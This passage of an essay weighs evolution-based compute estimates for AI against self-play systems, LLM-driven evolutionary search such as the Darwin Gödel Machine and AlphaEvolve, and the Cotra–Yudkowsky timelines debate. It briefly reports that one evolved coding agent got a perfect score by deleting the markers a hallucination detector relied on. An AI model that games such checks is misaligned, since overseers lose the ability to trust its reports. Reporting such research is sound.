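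These are one person's round guesses. Another comment on the post cites an estimate of 3.2 trillion tokens (fragments of words) of public text, or about 6 × 10^13 bits at 20 bits per token, although much of it is repetition. By either estimate, the text is a short summary that leaves out nearly everything people saw and heard. It contains what somebody thought worth writing down, such as which mushrooms are poisonous, why a bridge collapsed or how to prove a theorem. Creatures in a simulated world would have to discover for themselves what is worth noticing.

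The same discussion includes the objection that evolution gets too much credit, since the genome is far too small to specify a brain's synapses and nearly all of what an adult knows must therefore come from learning. The objection is probably right about how much is learned, but even a small amount of information can take an enormous search to find. A random 100-bit password fits on a scrap of paper, yet guessing it could take 10^30 attempts.

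The idea of inheritance can also be applied too broadly. Engineers have evolved brains, so everything they build, including computer chips, depends partly on evolution. A fairer test is to train a system without human examples and see what it can still learn.

### Learning without human examples

DeepMind first trained AlphaGo to play the board game Go by imitating expert players, then improved it through play against itself. Its successor, AlphaGo Zero, skipped the imitation and started from random moves. It won 100 games to none against the version of AlphaGo that had defeated the champion Lee Sedol. *A general reinforcement learning algorithm that masters chess, shogi, and Go through self-play* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2018) describes AlphaZero, which extended the method to other games. AlphaZero learned chess from the rules alone, playing 44 million games against itself in nine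 hours on some 5,000 specialised chips. After four hours it was stronger than Stockfish, a leading conventional chess program.

AlphaZero learned without human moves to copy, so human examples aren't needed for these games. But its worlds were extremely small. A Go board has 361 points, each empty, black or white, so a program can store any arrangement of stones in 72 bytes. The rules never change, both players see everything, and every game ends with a clear result. The program can always play a copy of itself, which gives it an opponent of the right strength. AlphaZero could also use the exact rules to try out moves before playing them, whereas no animal has a perfect copy of its surroundings to experiment on. It trained a separate network for each game, and each network could play only that game.

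People also contributed by choosing the games, which is easier to overlook. Go has survived for thousands of years partly because players can keep getting better at it for a lifetime. By choosing Go, DeepMind picked an environment that already allowed a long series of small improvements, and the designer of a simulated evolution has no comparable guarantee that their environment will.

Minecraft is a much richer test. *Mastering diverse control tasks through world models* (2025), by Hafner, Pasukonis and colleagues, describes DreamerV3, a program that learned to find diamonds in the game without recordings of human players. A player has to gather wood, make tools, mine stone and smelt iron before reaching a diamond. The designers knew these intermediate steps and rewarded the program for each of 12 items along the way, much as Avida's designers rewarded logic functions.

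Learning without human examples works well in worlds with a reliable score, including some fairly complicated ones. But no system trained this way has come close to the range of a language model. This may be because broad intelligence needs either human data or a far richer world. It may also be because developers have put less effort into this approach, since those who can download human text have little commercial reason to do without it.

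### Can stored data replace a world that responds?

Sempere objected that simulated brains need a simulated world. One commenter replied that providing one takes AI developers little extra computation, because training data may replace a complex environment, and where it doesn't, designers can simulate surroundings and other agents with much less computation than nature uses. Sempere mostly agreed but thought it was a matter of degree. For instance, training is harder to split among computers when many agents act on one another and on their surroundings.

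Another participant doubted this because covering the responses to every possible action would take a giant lookup table, which is much the same reason recordings can't replace a worm's soil. The participant added that AlphaGo had gained from self-play even after learning from experts. The first commenter answered that nobody has to collect the responses, because reinforcement learning produces them as it goes, in a simulator that may need little computation.

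Which of them is right depends on what the system has to learn. Stored text is enough for learning to predict the next word, because the text doesn't change when a model guesses wrong, but an animal's actions change its surroundings. Even so, a learner that picks up general rules can often predict the result of an action that nobody recorded, so the lookup table is too pessimistic a picture of it. For example, a model that has read thousands of bug reports can guess what a new piece of faulty code will do.

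Developers avoid relying on such guesses when they can. After training a language model on text, they commonly train it further by reinforcement learning on tasks such as programming, where a computer runs the model's code and reports whether it works. This training again requires an environment that responds to what the model does, but the environment can be small, partly because the model has already learned to program from the text.

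An evolutionary simulation has a further difficulty, because its environment also determines which creatures reproduce. Stored data, such as the plentiful records of what people wrote and did, can replace some of the experience from which a creature learns. But no record shows how many young each possible variant of a worm would have had, so the simulation would need another way to select creatures.

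### Evolution with a language model as the mutator

Some systems combine the two approaches by having a language model propose the mutations and a program select among the results. Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025) built one in *Darwin Gödel Machine*, on which Clune, who proposed AI-generating algorithms, also worked. The things that evolve are coding agents. Each consists of a language model and ordinary computer code that gives the model its tools and instructions. The model stays fixed, and the code is the genome. One round goes as follows:

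1. The program chooses a parent from an archive of earlier agents, favouring those with high scores and few offspring.
2. A language model reads a record of the parent's attempt at a programming task and suggests a general improvement.
3. The parent edits a copy of its own code to make the improvement.
4. The program tests this child on a set of programming tasks.
5. If the child can still edit code, it joins the archive, even if its score is lower than its parent's.

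Over 80 rounds, the best agent's success rate on SWE-bench, a collection of real software faults, rose from 20 to 50 per cent. In a separate run on a test in several programming languages, the success rate rose from 14.2 to 30.7 per cent. The gains were smaller when the researchers kept only the latest agent instead of an archive. Some of the best agent's ancestors did worse than their own parents, much as the first Avida program to perform EQU descended from one that had just lost a simpler function.

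Blind mutation would not work here, because random changes to a program's text nearly always break it. The system needed only about 80 children because the language model, a version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, could already program and interpret a record of a failure, and had been trained on a great deal of text about how people fix such failures. Evolution added better tools for viewing and editing files, and a procedure for generating several solutions and choosing among them. These additions made better use of the model's existing ability. With an untrained network in its place, the first parent would have written gibberish and produced no working offspring.

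Even with the inheritance, selection could still favor agents that exploited flaws in the test. In one experiment, the researchers selected for agents that didn't falsely claim to have used a tool. One agent got a perfect score by removing the markers that the researchers' detector relied on.

AlphaEvolve, from Google DeepMind, applies a similar loop to algorithms. A person supplies a starting program and a way to score it, and Gemini models propose changes after seeing some of the best earlier attempts. Novikov, Vũ and colleagues (2025) report in *AlphaEvolve* that the system found a way to multiply two four-by-four matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications, compared with 49 for the method that follows from Volker Strassen's 1969 algorithm. On two test problems, results got worse when the team removed the evolutionary part, and also when they used only a small language model. Selection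 therefore added something the model couldn't supply alone, at least on problems that a computer can score.

*Digital Red Queen* (2026), by Kumar, Bahlous-Boldi and colleagues, comes closer to artificial life. It uses Core War, a 1980s game that helped inspire Tierra. In the game, short programs try to disable one another in a shared memory. In each round, a language model evolves a new program to beat all the earlier champions. Over many rounds, the champions got better against programs written by people, which they had not faced during evolution. Champions from separate runs also came to behave more alike, although their code didn't, which resembles convergent evolution. This is further evidence that rivals can drive improvement in a very simple world. But the language model that wrote the champions had already learned about programming from people, whereas Ray's parasites evolved without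 that help.

None of these systems shows that a language model could choose useful mutations for a simulated animal. Language models are trained on millions of programs, but nobody has written a comparable literature on which changes to a worm's growth rules lead towards a mind.

### Does evolution's computation say anything about AI?

If AI can reach human abilities by such a different route, the 10^41 figure may be irrelevant to it. Yudkowsky (2021) argued this in *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines*, a dialogue with partly invented speakers. One speaker has added up the computation in all the brains before modern humans and got 10^43, though Yudkowsky notes that he has forgotten the exact figure. Yudkowsky answers that a human brain runs on about 20 watts, yet nobody expects general intelligence to arrive once computers can draw 20 watts. We dismiss that comparison because we know how differently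 brains and chips use energy. They also use computation very differently, and comparing them by computation seems more reasonable only because we know less about that difference.

*Biological Anchors* illustrates the worry with a Victorian scientist who wants to predict space travel. He sees that the moon travels through space and concludes that people will too once they can build ships as big as the moon.

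Yudkowsky also argued that the evolution figure was bound to be too high. Re-evolving the mind appealed to people because it required no idea of how to design one. As knowledge accumulates, the least computation needed by any known method tends to fall. Given what language models trained with 10^26 or 10^27 FLOP can do, he seems to have been right about the direction of the error.

Holden Karnofsky, who then helped to run Open Philanthropy, the foundation that had commissioned Cotra's report, replied that most of the criticism did not apply to it. He said that Cotra had treated her figures largely as soft upper bounds, because by the time somebody could afford the computation for a very wasteful method, somebody else would probably have found one that needed less. In a later exchange he added that it can be reasonable to guess that one process will need no more computation than another, even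 if the two are very different.

A commenter who defended Yudkowsky thought he would accept a ceiling based on a simulation of evolution that captured every relevant aspect, but nobody knows how much detail that requires. This uncertainty matters less if the ceiling rests on the belief that engineers have better methods than evolution, and the success of language models supports that belief.

Yudkowsky doubted that the methods of the time could produce human-level intelligence, and mostly expected the GPT design, scaled up to the size of a brain, to level off not far beyond GPT-3. Karnofsky thought that something fairly close to that design could well produce transformative AI. The evidence so far favours Karnofsky. Astral Codex Ten observed in February 2026 that the trends linking computation to performance had mostly held, and that no replacement for the existing approach had appeared.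 The main surprise was a jump around 2024, when developers began to let models compute for longer before answering. Yudkowsky's prediction has not quite been tested, because it was about the original design and training method, and developers have changed both.

Participants also discussed what to infer from an upper limit on computation that nobody expects to reach. One suggested that someone who knows only that a task is possible with 10^43 FLOP and impossible with 10^23 should guess there is a 50% chance that 10^33 is enough. A critic replied that algorithms don't behave like that. The critic argued that an evolutionary search would still be far too weak with 10,000 times more computation than people could afford, and that a limit derived from evolution needn't apply to neural networks.

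The suggested rule shows how the compute needed to simulate the environment would affect a forecast. If 5 × 10^26 FLOP is too little for general intelligence and 10^41 is enough, the halfway point on a logarithmic scale is about 7 × 10^33. If the upper limit is 10^48 instead, the halfway point is about 2 × 10^37. Adding seven orders of magnitude for the environment therefore raises the estimate by three and a half. But the rule is for people with no other evidence, and AI itself now provides much better evidence.

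Cotra's later revision of her forecast hardly involved evolution. Her 2020 report had put the median date for transformative AI at around 2050. *Two-year update on my personal AI timelines* (Cotra, 2022) moved the median to 2040, with a 15 per cent chance by 2030, 35 per cent by 2036 and 60 per cent by 2050. One reason was that she had lowered her threshold for transformative AI, because she now thought automating most AI research would be enough. She also now thought that training on short tasks might be sufficient, and progress had been faster than expected.

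Astral Codex Ten's retrospective traces most of the forecast's error to algorithmic progress, which made training about three times as efficient each year, whereas Cotra had assumed a gain of about 30 per cent a year. The choice of anchors mattered little, since keeping only the one based on a human brain that plans hours to days ahead would barely change the result. The forecast's record is therefore almost no evidence about whether 10^41 was a sound estimate for evolution.

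Yudkowsky reopened the argument in December 2025 with *Contradict my take on OpenPhil's past AI beliefs*, and in the comments called his old critique "clearly correct in retrospect". Others disagreed. One pointed out that in 2017 he had made an even-odds bet that AI would kill everyone by 2030, and didn't find it obvious that Cotra's dates had proved less accurate. Another noted that her report had predicted billion-dollar training runs by 2025, while a group of experienced forecasters, asked in 2022, expected the largest run of 2024 to cost $35 million. Both sides were judging predictions about dates and spending on neural networks, and the accuracy of those predictions doesn't show what it would take to evolve a mind from a worm.
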